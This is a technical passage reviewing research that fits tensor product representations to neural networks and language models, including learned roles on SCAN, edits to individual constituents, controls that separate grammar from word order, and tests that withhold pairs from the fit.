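The 2018 version required the researcher to guess the roles. This works for reversing a list, but for harder tasks nobody may guess the right ones. Soulos and colleagues had this problem with their recurrent network for translating commands in a task called SCAN, where "jump opposite left" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump". Commands can be joined with "and" or with "after", which reverses the order, so "jump left after walk twice" becomes "walk, walk, turn left, jump". The network encoded each command in 100 numbers and translated 98.47 per cent of the test commands correctly.

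None of the usual role schemes described the model's vectors well. Left-to-right, right-to-left, tree and bag-of-words roles all scored below 7 per cent, and bidirectional roles scored 10.72 per cent. The best hand-written scheme, based on neighbours, scored 44.00 per cent.

Soulos and colleagues therefore built a fitting method called ROLE, which learns the roles along with its other parameters. A second recurrent network processes the command in both directions and computes 50 weights for each word. The weights sum to 1, and the word's role vector is the weighted average of 50 learned role vectors. Extra terms in the training objective favour giving one role nearly all the weight and discourage two words in a command from sharing a role. The SCAN network was trained without these terms, so any discrete roles that ROLE found in it must have come from its ordinary training.

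With these learned roles, accuracy rose to 94.83 per cent. However, a word's role could be a mixture of several roles, and a mixture could carry information about the surrounding words that is unrelated to position. Soulos and colleagues therefore ran two stricter versions. When they replaced each mixture with its strongest role, accuracy fell to 81.71 per cent and varied considerably between runs. When they used those strongest roles as fixed labels and fitted a new TPR to them, accuracy recovered to 92.44 per cent. This last result seems the best evidence for discrete structure, because each word then has exactly one role from a fixed set.

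ROLE used only 16 of the 50 roles available. By studying which words received each role, the researchers wrote 47 rules that correctly predict every word's role in 98.7 per cent of commands. In "jump around left after walk thrice", the roles are 11 for "jump", 36 for "around", 8 for "left", 17 for "after", 4 for "walk" and 46 for "thrice". Role 8 marks the last word before "after", and role 46 marks the last word of the command that follows "after". Marking the last word is useful because "twice" and "thrice" can only appear there. Role 17 appears only in commands with "after", and role 30 is given only to "and", so the decoder could use these roles to tell whether there are two commands and which to carry out first.

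The hand-written schemes did so badly because few people would have guessed these rules. Soulos and colleagues suggest that such a convoluted scheme may also explain why networks trained on SCAN often fail on new kinds of command. ROLE fitted three of the four sentence networks from 2018 more closely than any hand-written scheme did, but the bag of words fitted most of them nearly as well, and the researchers found no evidence of compositional structure in these networks.

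In the 2026 work, McCoy and colleagues went back to hand-written roles. They wanted to study how networks encode structure without also having to discover what the networks encode, so they chose inputs whose structure was already fairly clear.

### Letter lists in four kinds of network

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues began by testing whether the result for recurrent networks would hold for other designs. They trained four kinds of network to copy, reverse and interleave lists of letters, ten times for each combination of network and task. They fitted all five role schemes to each trained network, making 600 fits in total.

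The four kinds of network process a list differently. A multilayer perceptron takes in all the letters at once, and a recurrent network takes them one at a time. A transformer produces a separate vector for each letter, so each vector may need to hold only one filler and one role, which makes the standard transformer a fairly easy case for the theory. The researchers designed a bottleneck transformer as a harder case. Its decoder can use only the vector at the first position, so the encoder has to pack the whole list into that vector.

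Bidirectional roles fitted all twelve combinations of model and task. Eleven averaged above 0.99, and the lowest average was 0.973, for bottleneck transformers that reversed lists. Left-to-right roles generally did better than right-to-left ones for copying and worse for reversing, as in 2018, and the bag of words always did badly.

When McCoy and colleagues trained the same designs to put letters in alphabetical order, the bag of words again fitted reasonably well. But even the best scheme for each design fitted imperfectly, with averages from 0.871 for the standard transformer to 0.979 for the perceptron and the bottleneck transformer. The sorting networks may combine several kinds of role or follow the TPR form only roughly. The near-perfect results therefore apply to tasks that require the network to preserve order, where there is a clear guess about the roles.

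### What a full stop contains

A language model has no single vector for a whole sentence. As the nearest equivalent, McCoy and colleagues used the activation at the full stop, the first token whose activation can depend on the whole sentence. They call it the period encoding. They took it from five layers in each of seven language models, using three kinds of text: lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet.", and longer sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer."

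The language models have no component that turns a period's encoding back into a sentence, so for each model, layer and kind of text, the researchers trained five small transformers to reproduce the words from the real encoding. A decoder's output counted as correct only if every word was right and in place. The decoders were correct for all the simple sentences, and typically for more than 85 per cent of lists and more than half of the longer sentences.

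The researchers then gave the same decoders fitted vectors. For the simple sentences, with the roles subject, verb and object, the output was again always correct. For lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real encodings. Using the previous word as each word's role did substantially worse, even though no list repeated a word and these roles could therefore, in principle, specify the order completely.

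For the longer sentences, bidirectional roles did much better than grammatical ones. This was surprising because earlier work had found plenty of grammatical information inside language models. McCoy and colleagues thought the cause might be their decoders, which they had trained to produce words in order. They trained new decoders to write out the sentence's grammatical structure from the same fitted vectors, but bidirectional roles still did better. The vector at the full stop seems to encode mainly word order, from which a decoder can work out the grammar.

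On these longer sentences, the fitted vectors often did better than the real ones. For the middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, the decoder scored 0.71 on the model's own period encodings and 0.96 on the fitted ones, although it had trained only on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues think the real encodings follow the bidirectional structure imperfectly. The decoder learns to rely on that structure, and the fitted vectors contain it without the noise. They also use this result in a wider argument about how far networks are symbolic.

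It also shows a weakness in approximation accuracy as a measure. The equation uses the actual words and their positions, so it can restore a word that the model's own activation has partly lost. The decoder scored 0.96 on the fitted vectors but only 0.71 on the real ones, so the higher score shows that the decoder can use the fitted vectors, not that the real ones contain as much information.

A more serious limitation is that the decoder isn't part of the language model. The experiment shows that the information is in the full stop and that a TPR can reproduce it in a form the decoder can use, but the language model itself might never use that information.

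### Replacing everything gpt-oss-20b computes about an input

The next experiment removes the separate decoder. McCoy and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b six tasks and replaced its activations for the input with the fitted vectors, so the model had to produce its answer from those vectors.

In the arithmetic task, the model evaluated expressions such as 7 + -6 * 3. In the logic task, it received two premises, such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", and had to choose the first valid conclusion from a list of four. In the coding task, it had to predict the result of a short Python program that defines two functions and two lists of letters, then applies one of the functions to one of the lists. The other three tasks were to rewrite a sentence in the passive voice, in the present tense, and as a question. To change the tense, the model has to find each verb's subject,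 because English present-tense verbs differ between singular and plural. Without any replacement, the model scored 0.76 on logic and at least 0.94 on every other task.

Every prompt began with the same instructions and at least one solved example, and the researchers left the activations for this part unchanged. They replaced every activation in all 25 layers from the first token that varied between inputs to the end of the prompt. They fitted the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b separately for each layer and used the same fit for every token in that layer. The model then generated its answer as usual, attending to the replaced vectors. The work took more than 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, so the researchers studied only one model this way.

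Because each token's activation can contain traces of earlier tokens, a role scheme now also has to specify which words each activation contains. The table shows what the five schemes predict for the word "helped" in "The spy helped the poet."

| Role scheme | Predicted contents of the activation for "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | "The", "spy" and "helped", all with the same role |
| Bidirectional, own token | "helped" as 3rd of 3 |
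| Bidirectional, all tokens so far | "The" as 1st of 3, "spy" as 2nd of 3, "helped" as 3rd of 3 |
| Task-specific, own token | "helped" as verb |
| Task-specific, all tokens so far | "The" as subject's article at the verb, "spy" as subject at the verb, "helped" as verb at the verb |

The bidirectional positions refer to the sentence so far, because the model has not yet received the rest. By the time it reaches "poet", "spy" has become the 2nd of 5. In the last scheme, each role combines the position of the word with the position of the token whose activation contains it. McCoy and colleagues give the example "The tall poet helped the spy". The word "tall" describes the poet and has little to do with the spy, so it probably affects the activations at "poet" and "spy" differently. A scheme with a single role for "tall" could not represent that difference.

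The last scheme fitted best on all six tasks. Its average accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own on every task. The gap was largest in arithmetic, possibly because the fit adds up one term per token and so has no term for the product of two numbers. Schemes that put only one word in each activation did worse than the corresponding schemes with all the words so far. This suggests that gpt-oss-20b stores information about several words in each activation and that its answers depend on that information.

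The roles in these fits can include a lot of context. McCoy and colleagues wrote a separate parsing program for each kind of task, based on their own understanding of it. In the coding task, a role might be "second element of list y, which comes first in the program". In arithmetic, a number's role includes its place, whether it is negative and which operators come before it. The more context a role includes, the more of the task's structure comes from the parsing program and the less the fit has to explain. They also used the same roles in all 25 layers, though they think it likely that different layers encode different things. This can still work because the fit doesn't have to use distinctions that are absent from a particular layer.

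The scoring also leaves some doubt, because it counted any correct answer, whether or not the model would have given it from its own activations. On the logic task, where the model was wrong about a quarter of the time, runs with replaced representations and normal runs could score similarly while making different mistakes.

### Do more roles simply fit better?

A scheme with more roles has more adjustable values, and models with more adjustable values usually fit better. These comparisons might therefore reflect only the size of each scheme.

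McCoy and colleagues answer with cases where the scheme with fewer roles does better. On letter lists, 21 bidirectional roles did better than 729 neighbour roles in all twelve combinations of network and task. On lists of nouns, 12 bidirectional roles did better than 301 roles based on the preceding word. In the logic task, the best scheme had 1,772 roles, fewer than the bidirectional scheme's 1,956. In the coding task, even the task-specific scheme limited to one word per activation, with 99 roles, did slightly better than the bidirectional scheme with 1,329.

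The comparison with neighbour roles has two problems. Neighbour roles can't distinguish every pair of lists. For instance, A A B A A A and A A A B A A consist of the same letters between the same neighbours, though such cases are rare in random lists. The 729 neighbour roles also had to share vectors of only 20 numbers, so they overlapped much more than the 21 roles did. The comparison between left-to-right and right-to-left roles avoids both problems. Each scheme has six roles and specifies a list completely, so the number of roles can't explain the difference in their scores. In 2018, left-to-right roles scored 87 per cent on copying and 6 per cent on reversing, while right-to-left roles scored 11 per cent on copying and 99 per cent on reversing.

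The objection still partly applies to gpt-oss-20b. In five of the six tasks, the winning scheme had more roles than the bidirectional scheme with all the words so far: 185 against 94 in arithmetic, 3,771 against 1,329 in coding, 1,130 against 993 for passives and tense, and 1,283 against 1,038 for questions. In the three language tasks, the winner was only slightly more accurate. These fits alone cannot rule out that the model tracks plain word order and that the grammatical scheme benefits from its extra roles. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and for passives and tense they rely instead on edits that separate grammar from word order.

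### Why the parts need their own test

Replacing a whole activation tests the sum of its parts, and different parts can have the same sum. Suppose every sentence in an experiment has one subject and one object. If a fit adds a vector v to the term for every possible subject and subtracts v from the term for every possible object, the total for each sentence doesn't change, and neither does the approximation accuracy, however large v is. A researcher who then assumed that the term for "spy" as subject is what the network stores about the spy would be wrong by v.

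McCoy and colleagues demonstrate a related problem with two networks they built to have known structures. The first network's encoder computed a TPR from random filler and role vectors. The second's instead used a separate random vector for every combination of letter and position. They trained only the decoders, and both networks learned to copy lists almost perfectly. DISCOVER then fitted both networks well, even though the second had no shared fillers or roles. The two could be distinguished only by testing the fit on combinations withheld from the fitting.

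Whole replacement also removes whatever the TPR failed to capture, whereas an edit leaves it in place. If that remainder contains a second trace of the old word, the model might keep responding to the old word after an edit, and whole replacement would not reveal this. After their replacement results on SCAN, Soulos and colleagues asked whether the vectors for individual words had the right effects on the decoder, and they began to change one word at a time.

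## Edits tested on small networks and sentence summaries

Soulos and colleagues performed the first constituent surgery on their SCAN network, which translates commands into sequences of actions. The network has no attention, so the decoder's only information about the command is the encoder's 100 numbers. If an edit removes a word from those numbers, the decoder can't recover it from anywhere else.

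### Replacing words in a command

Soulos gives the simplest case in slides for a talk. Subtracting "jump" from the vector for "jump twice" and adding "run" should change the output from "jump, jump" to "run, run".

The main example, from Soulos and colleagues, is harder. The network translates "jump opposite left" as "turn left, turn left, jump". With "around" in place of "opposite", the command means to turn and jump four times, so the edit should turn three actions into eight: "turn left, jump, turn left, jump, turn left, jump, turn left, jump". By the rules that the researchers had worked out for this network, "opposite" has role 2 here and "around" would have role 3. The change also affects "left", which has role 26 after "opposite" but role 22 after "around". The full edit therefore has four terms:

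target(jump opposite left) − TPR(2:opposite) − TPR(26:left) + TPR(3:around) + TPR(22:left)

Only "jump" keeps both its filler and its role. Half of the edit concerns a word that is the same in both commands.

The researchers replaced a word only with another of the same grammatical category, such as "left" with "right" or "twice" with "thrice". They did not swap "and" with "after", although SCAN's grammar allows it, because the swap affects too many roles. In "jump left after walk twice", replacing "after" with "and" would give the other four words new roles. For example, "left" has role 8 as the last word before "after", but no word has role 8 in a command with "and". The edit would have to replace every filler-role pair in the vector, so it would no longer test a change to one part.

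To see whether edits could build on one another, the researchers applied several in a row to the same vector. The table shows a chain that starts from "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice". The network gave the correct output at every step.

| Edit | Role | Output | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (turn right, turn right, jump) × 3, (turn left, run) × 2 | 13 |
| "run" to "look" | 11 | (turn right, turn right, jump) × 3, (turn left, look) × 2 | 13 |
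| "jump" to "walk" | 10 | (turn right, turn right, walk) × 3, (turn left, look) × 2 | 13 |
| "left" to "right" | 36 | (turn right, turn right, walk) × 3, (turn right, look) × 2 | 13 |
| "twice" to "thrice" | 8 | (turn right, turn right, walk) × 3, (turn right, look) × 3 | 15 |
| "opposite" to "around" | 17 | (turn right, walk) × 12, (turn right, look) × 3 | 30 |

None of these five replacements changes the role of another word, so each takes one subtraction and one addition. The last replacement doubles the length of the output.

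An earlier workshop version of the paper prints a shorter chain from the same command, in which "run" becomes "look" and then "opposite" becomes "around". In its final output, the eleventh turn is wrongly to the left instead of the right, and the last "look" is missing. The paper doesn't comment on these mistakes, so they may be misprints, but an output like this would count as a complete failure even though 26 of its 28 actions are right.

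### How accuracy changes over a chain of edits

Soulos and colleagues counted a random chain of edits as successful only if the output was correct at each step. Accuracy was 98.5 per cent with no edits, which is the network's own accuracy, and stayed above 83 per cent for any number of successive edits.

Some decline is expected because a longer chain needs more correct outputs. A chain of five edits needs six, counting the output for the original command. The unedited network gets 98.5 per cent of commands right, so it would get six unrelated commands right about 91 per cent of the time. The edits therefore account for only part of the decline.

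The algebra also shows that errors in the fit don't build up along the chain. Write fit(S) for the fitted vector of a command S, including b, and e(S) for whatever the fit misses, so that the network's own vector is fit(S) + e(S). An edit from S to S′ removes the pairs that occur only in S and adds those that occur only in S′. This is the same as subtracting the whole of fit(S) and adding the whole of fit(S′):

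fit(S) + e(S) − fit(S) + fit(S′) = fit(S′) + e(S)

A second edit, to S″, gives fit(S″) + e(S). After any number of edits, the vector is the fit for the latest command plus the leftover e(S) from the first.

Surgery therefore differs from replacing the whole vector in that it keeps the leftover, e(S). A successful edit shows that the leftover contains no trace of the old word strong enough to override the new one. But an edit from one complete command to another depends only on the fits to the whole commands, so it can't show that the fitted vector for a single pair is right on its own. If a fit has shifted amounts between roles without changing the totals, those amounts cancel in these edits too.

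### Letter lists

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on their networks for copying, reversing and interleaving lists of letters. For example, a network for reversing lists would turn W X C into C X W. If they subtract the fitted vector for C in third position and add the one for D in third position, the decoder should produce D X W instead. They ran a set of 1,000 edits using the fitted vectors from the bidirectional role scheme. Accuracy was near perfect for all three tasks and all three designs tested (the multilayer perceptron, the recurrent network and the bottleneck transformer).

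They left out the standard transformer because a single filler-role pair was enough to describe each of its vectors, so an edit would replace nearly everything in the vector. Copying in the vector for another letter would do the same, and the result wouldn't show that one part of a vector can change while the others stay in place. In the bottleneck transformer, by contrast, an edit to one letter could damage up to five others.

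The high accuracy isn't surprising, because these decoders had already performed almost perfectly on whole fitted vectors. The leftover e(S) evidently had little effect on their output, so fit(S′) + e(S) should work nearly as well as fit(S′).

The perceptron is an especially easy case because much of the structure is there by design. It joins the vectors of all the letters end to end and passes them through linear layers, so at that point its representation is exactly a sum of one vector per letter and position. The edited vector comes one step later, after an operation that sets negative numbers to zero, which could have broken the sum. The recurrent network and the bottleneck transformer have no such built-in sum over positions, so their results are better evidence that training produces this structure.

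### Older sentence encoders

Copying, reversing and SCAN all have exact rules, and a network can't follow them without keeping track of order. The four sentence encoders from the 2018 work had less regular tasks, and Soulos and colleagues found no evidence of compositional structure in them, though they called this result "not definitive". The table gives the squared error of each fit as a percentage of the bag-of-words error for the same encoder, so lower numbers are better.

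| Encoder | Learned roles | Tree positions | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 93 | 179 | 100 |
| Skip-thought | 105 | 109 | 100 |
| Stanford sentiment model | 59 | 64 | 100 |
| SPINN | 79 | 101 | 100 |

For InferSent, 50 learned roles reduced the error by only 7 per cent compared with a bag of words, which ignores word order. When each word had to have a single discrete role, the fit was a third worse than with the bag of words. For Skip-thought, the bag of words fitted best.

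The sentiment model fits the researchers' conclusion least well. Learned roles cut its error by about 40 per cent and tree positions did almost as well, which makes sense because this model combines words step by step up a parse tree. A scheme with tree positions could always match the bag of words by giving every position the same vector, yet for InferSent its error was 79 per cent higher. A poor fit may therefore mean that the fitting procedure missed a better solution, and it can't rule out structure that wasn't tested.

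Soulos and colleagues report no edits to these encoders. If a bag of words is the right description, an edit could test little beyond swapping one word for another.

They thought transformers were more promising to study because these networks had handled syntax much better. But ROLE needs a single vector per sentence, which was an obstacle until the period encodings of 2026 supplied one.

### Full stops in seven language models

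The edits to period encodings used the same seven language models as the fits: GPT-2 XL (the oldest, from 2019), Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-3-27b.

To keep the edits simple, McCoy and colleagues used only lists of five nouns, such as "lion, trouble, kindness, pepper, rubber", and two-clause sentences in a fixed pattern, such as "The spy helped the poet, and the baker called the teacher." For each kind of text, they fitted new TPRs and trained new decoders to write out the words from the model's real period encodings. The lists had bidirectional roles, while the sentences had six roles: the subject, verb and object of each clause.

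Each edit replaced one word chosen at random from a list, or one subject or object chosen at random from a sentence. Changing "baker" to "lawyer" in the example means subtracting "baker" as the subject of the second clause and adding "lawyer" in the same role. The decoder should then write the whole sentence with only that word changed. McCoy and colleagues again ran 1,000 edits. Accuracy was high, and in all cases close to the accuracy for the language model's own encodings.

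The right standard of comparison is how well the decoder reconstructs a text from a real encoding. These decoders do not always do this perfectly, and an edit that works exactly as intended can't be expected to do better. The edited vector is fit(S′) + e(S), so it keeps whatever noise the real encoding of S had, unlike a whole fitted vector.

These edits are a harder test than those on letter lists because the leftover is much larger, judging by Zhang and McCoy's separate fits to full stops. The results suggest that the decoder usually did not rely on any trace of the old word in the leftover.

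However, these edits can't show which kind of role the models use, because the texts have a fixed pattern. In the two-clause sentences, for example, the subject of the first clause is always the second word, so an edit based on grammar would be the same as one based on word position.

### The network's own decoder and an added one

In the same talk, Soulos compares the SCAN network to two students who share a programming assignment. Encoder turns the input into a data structure, and Decoder produces the output from it. Nobody tells them what format to use, so they have to agree on one. Constituent surgery changes one field in the data structure before Decoder receives it. If the output changes in the right way, the researchers have worked out the format the students use.

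The encoder and decoder of the letter-list networks were also trained together, and the edited vector is the decoder's only source of information about the input. A correct output after an edit is therefore direct evidence that the network uses the structure the researchers changed.

The decoders for the period encodings had no part in the language model's training and learned to read the encodings afterwards. Each is a six-layer transformer with activations of 1,024 numbers and roughly 75 million parameters in its layers alone. Like a probe, a network of that size can learn to extract information that the language model never uses.

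The edits still show more than an ordinary probe would by detecting "baker" somewhere in the vector. Neither the decoders nor the fits were trained on edited encodings. If changing one term changed one word and left the rest of the sentence alone, the encoding must hold the words in a form that lets them vary separately.

But the experiment doesn't show that the same edit would change what the language model writes. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour they reproduced in their period experiments was the new decoder's. In a running language model, later tokens can also attend directly to the activations at "baker" and at every word after it, which an edit to the full stop doesn't change. The model might keep writing about the baker, either because it gets the word from those activations or because it doesn't use the full stop's summary at all.

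## Control experiments on word order and unseen combinations

McCoy and colleagues also performed constituent surgery inside gpt-oss-20b and checked the answers that the model itself then gave, without an added decoder. The intervention accuracy, which is the share of edits after which the model gives the answer that the edited structure calls for, averaged about 90 per cent over 31 kinds of edit. The researchers ran control experiments to test two alternative explanations for this success. Moving an adjective to another noun also changes its position in the sentence, so the edits might change only word positions and not grammatical roles. The edits would also work equally well if the network stored "popular as the object's adjective" as a single unit rather than as a separate filler and role.

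### The same move in word order, a different move in grammar

The researchers separated grammar from word order by pairing edits that make the same shift in word order but different shifts in grammatical structure. The table shows one pair. Its sentences are the model's outputs when it changes the past tense to the present, so the inputs have "recognized" instead of "recognizes".

| Edit | Output before | Output after |
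|---|---|---|
| A | The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian. | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian. |
| B | The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian. | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian. |

Both edits move "popular" from the fifth word position to the eighth. Grammatically, edit A moves it from a phrase describing the subject to the object itself, and edit B moves it from the object to a phrase describing the object.

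McCoy and colleagues calculated the vectors for each edit from their fit with grammatical roles, then tried both edits on both sentences. If the model tracks only word order, the edits should be interchangeable, so all four combinations should succeed. If it tracks grammar, each edit should work only on its own sentence. In that case, the algebra implies that applying edit A to sentence B should leave "popular" where it is. Edit A adds the word as the object's adjective, a role it already has in sentence B, so the edit adds it a second time and subtracts it from a role it never had.

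The intervention accuracies for this pair fit the grammatical account perfectly:

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sentence B | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The two zeros alone would be weaker evidence than they seem. Even if the model tracked only word order, a fit with grammatical labels would give "object's adjective" a vector averaged over all the places where such an adjective can stand, and the two edits would still differ. The two successes are harder to explain this way, because vectors that stood for a single place could hardly work in both edits. Edit A uses the fitted vectors for "popular" as the object's adjective to put the word in eighth place, and edit B uses them to remove it from fifth place.

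### Where the two edits overlap

The researchers ran the same test with the adjective moving towards the start of the sentence, with relative clauses instead of prepositional phrases, and with sentences being put into the passive. This made eight pairs of edits. On their own sentences, the edits succeeded between 94 and 100 per cent of the time. Of the sixteen mismatched combinations, twelve scored 0.07 or less. The other four scored between 0.38 and 0.61, and all involved relative clauses.

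The least clear result comes from the tense task, where "careful" moves from ninth word to fifth.

| Edit | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| C | The miner who the professor stops advises the careful ambassador. | The miner who the careful professor stops advises the ambassador. |
| D | The miner stops the professor who advises the careful ambassador. | The miner stops the careful professor who advises the ambassador. |

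| | Edit C | Edit D |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence C | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Sentence D | 0.61 | 1.00 |

McCoy and colleagues count this as support for grammar, since the mismatched edits still do clearly worse than the matched ones. That is fair, but a model that tracked grammar alone should have scored close to zero on the mismatched edits. One explanation is that gpt-oss-20b mixes linear and grammatical roles. McCoy and colleagues say it is plausible that networks sometimes do this when they explain the design of a different experiment.

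Another explanation does not involve word order. In both sentences, "careful" starts out describing the object of "advises", which is the main verb in sentence C but belongs to the relative clause in sentence D. If the model represents an adjective's relation to the nearest verb more strongly than the difference between main and subordinate clauses, the two edits would share part of their vectors. The prepositional phrases have no such overlap, which would explain why those results are so clean. However, neither explanation accounts for the variation between tasks. Edit C scored 0.61 on sentences like D in the tense task, but the corresponding edit scored only 0.07 in the passive task. Edits calculated from a fit with word-order roles would help here, because they should succeed on both sentences to the extent that the model relies on order.

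The test covers two of the three language tasks. No crossed test backs up the grammatical fit for turning statements into questions.

### Leaving pairs out of the fit

The crossed test doesn't show whether the model combines words with roles or stores each combination as a unit. A good fit doesn't show this either, as Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) demonstrated with the Othello network in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They trained a probe with the form of a TPR, in which the 64 squares of the board were roles and the three possible contents of a square (own stone, opponent's stone, empty) were fillers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, in which each of the 192 combinations of square and content had its own random vector and a board was the sum of 64 of them. This probe read the boards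 with 99 per cent accuracy, although the combinations shared no structure.

McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld certain letter-position pairs when they fitted their TPRs. For example, the lists used for fitting might never have C in third position, though they would include C in other positions and other letters in third position. The fitted TPR can correctly calculate the vector for the missing pair only if the network combines letters with positions by a general rule.

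The experiment withholds these pairs only from the fit. The target model was trained on them as usual, so the test concerns how its vectors are organised, not whether it can handle new combinations.

In the letter lists, the researchers withheld A from the first position, B from the second, and so on up to F from the sixth. They defined roles by counting positions from both ends, so they also withheld A from the sixth position from the right, B from the fifth, and so on up to F from the last. All the test lists had six letters, so both ways of counting pick out the same places. The researchers used the letter-position pairs with B and E to tune the fitting procedure and kept the other four for the final test.

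The experiment on the language models used sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "The librarian behind the painter who advised the reporter encouraged the magician...", because withheld information could leak into the fit if the sentences varied. Suppose the fitting data never include "doctor" as the subject but do include it in a phrase just after the subject. In varied sentences, these two roles can fall on the same word position. A model that partly tracked word order would then give them similar vectors, and the fit would capture some information about "doctor" as subject. In a fixed pattern, withholding a word from a grammatical role also withholds it from a word position. This experiment needs grammar and word order to coincide, whereas the crossed test needed them to differ, so it can't show which of the two the model uses.

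### What a guesser could score

To judge the results, McCoy and colleagues calculated the best score possible if the network stored every pair as a separate unit. For example, a test list might be A M C D Q W, when the data used for the fit never had A in first position, C in third or D in fourth. The fit can place M, Q and W correctly because those pairs were in its data. Even if it can also identify A, C and D as the other letters, it can only guess their order. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to order three letters, and one of them is right, so the expected accuracy is 1/6. With n withheld pairs, it is 1/n!, where n! means n × (n − 1) × ... × 1.

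This baseline is 1 for one withheld pair, 0.5 for two, 0.17 for three, 0.04 for four and 0.008 for five. A single withheld pair can't count as evidence, because only one place is left for the remaining letter. The baseline is also generous, because it assumes that the fit makes no mistakes on familiar pairs and correctly identifies the leftover letters. Guessing any letter of the alphabet for each gap would score close to zero.

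On the letter lists, average accuracy was well above the baseline for larger numbers of withheld pairs in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, though it sometimes varied widely between runs. The exception was the standard transformer trained to interleave lists, even though the fits to that network had been perfect on the pairs with B and E. The outcome therefore seems to depend on which pairs the researchers withhold.

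The full stops clearly passed the test in all seven language models, both after lists of five nouns and after two-clause sentences. Some of the fits did no better than the baseline, but only at the first layer. In gpt-oss-20b, where the researchers again replaced every activation for the variable part of the input, five of the six tasks passed and arithmetic failed.

### A penalty that favours shared dimensions

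Many of these results depend on an addition to the fitting procedure. If filler vectors have at least as many entries as there are fillers, and role vectors at least as many as there are roles, a fitted TPR can degenerate into a list of separate vectors, one for each filler-role pair. It then can't predict pairs that were missing from the fitting data, even if the network is perfectly systematic. Using vectors with fewer entries would prevent this, but vectors with too few entries can't describe the network.

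McCoy and colleagues instead kept the vectors long and added a penalty for using many of their entries. The quantity to minimise becomes

loss = squared error + λ · L2,1(F) + λ · L2,1(R)

Here F is a table with one column for each filler's vector, R is the same for the roles, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The L2,1 norm of a table is the sum of the lengths of its rows, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose there are two fillers with two entries each. If the rows of F are (3, 0) and (0, 4), each filler uses a different entry, and the norm is 3 + 4 = 7. If the rows are (3, 4) and (0, 0), both fillers use the first entry and neither uses the second, and the norm is 5. The squared numbers add up to 25 in both cases, so an ordinary penalty on size would be the same for both. The L2,1 penalty is lower in the second case, and it tends to reduce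 whole rows to zero.

The researchers chose λ by trying several values on held-out pairs that they did not use in the final test. The table shows the accuracy on these pairs with no penalty and with the best penalty.

| Target | Withheld pairs per input | Baseline | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, copying | 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network, interleaving | 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
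| Bottleneck transformer, interleaving | 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-27b, full stop after a list | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, full stop after a list | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2-13B, full stop after a list | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-20b, logic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b, code | 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

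In the lists with full stops, every noun was in a position where it had never appeared during fitting. The decoder got nearly nine in ten of these lists right with the penalty and essentially none without it. McCoy and colleagues tuned the penalty on these three models and used the same value, λ = 0.001, for all seven.

### Can the penalty create the structure it finds?

Although the penalty has a large effect, in principle it can't create the regularity, because it changes only the fit and not the network's own vectors. If those vectors followed no rule, forcing the fit to share dimensions would make it less accurate on familiar pairs and no more accurate on unfamiliar ones.

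McCoy and colleagues checked this with their two artificial networks, one that encodes lists of letters as TPRs and one that adds up an unrelated random vector for each pair of letter and position. They left both encoders untrained because training alone might have made the separate vectors systematic.

They fitted TPRs to both networks as in the main experiments, with pairs withheld. On lists containing those pairs, the fit to the first network remained accurate, but the fit to the second failed completely. The procedure evidently finds a general rule when there is one, but not when the vectors are random.

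Trained networks may lie between these two extremes, using a general rule but also adding something specific to each pair. The researchers chose the penalty that generalised best, so their results show that the general rule is enough to produce a correct output, but not that it is all the networks use. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the networks encode systematic pairings either instead of separate units or in addition to them.

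The penalty was unnecessary for some fits. Without it, accuracy on the tuning pairs was 1.00 for the multilayer perceptrons and standard transformers on all three letter tasks, and for gpt-oss-20b on passives, tense and questions.

Zhang and McCoy also withheld pairs, but they list no such penalty among their settings. For recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers, they withheld one number from each position. Their filler and role vectors had 64 entries, far more than the 20 numbers and handful of positions required, so the fits could have treated every pair as a unit. On lists with at least one withheld pair, the decoders were correct 94 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 82 per cent for one copying network to 100 per cent for two others.

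That figure is less impressive than it sounds. If Zhang and McCoy drew these lists at random, about 88 per cent of them contain only one withheld pair, and the guesser from the 1/n! calculation would also score about 94 per cent overall. The fit to the vectors is better evidence. It explained 95 per cent of the variance on familiar lists and 93 per cent on lists with withheld pairs. A fit with no information about one number in six would probably have lost much more than two percentage points. The result was similar for models that turn sentences into vectors. When Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns from subject position and seven others from object position, the variance explained fell from 97 to 95 per cent.

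### The failure on arithmetic

In the arithmetic task, the data used for fitting never had 1, 2 or 3 as the first number, 4, 5 or 6 as the second, or 7, 8 or 9 as the third, with or without a minus sign. On the tuning pairs, accuracy with two withheld numbers was 0.43 even with the best penalty, below the guessing baseline's 0.50.

The true baseline is probably higher still, because the 1/n! calculation assumes that any misplaced item makes the output wrong. That is true for copying, but in an expression such as 3 * 4 + 5, a guesser who swaps the first two numbers still gets the right answer.

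McCoy and colleagues say only that noise and other extraneous factors could cause such failures. The task has few fillers, and the fit was missing three of the nine nonzero digits in each position, which left it little to learn a general rule from. The model may also have started calculating before the end of the input. An activation that contains the product of two numbers depends on both jointly, so a sum with one term per number can't predict it for new combinations.

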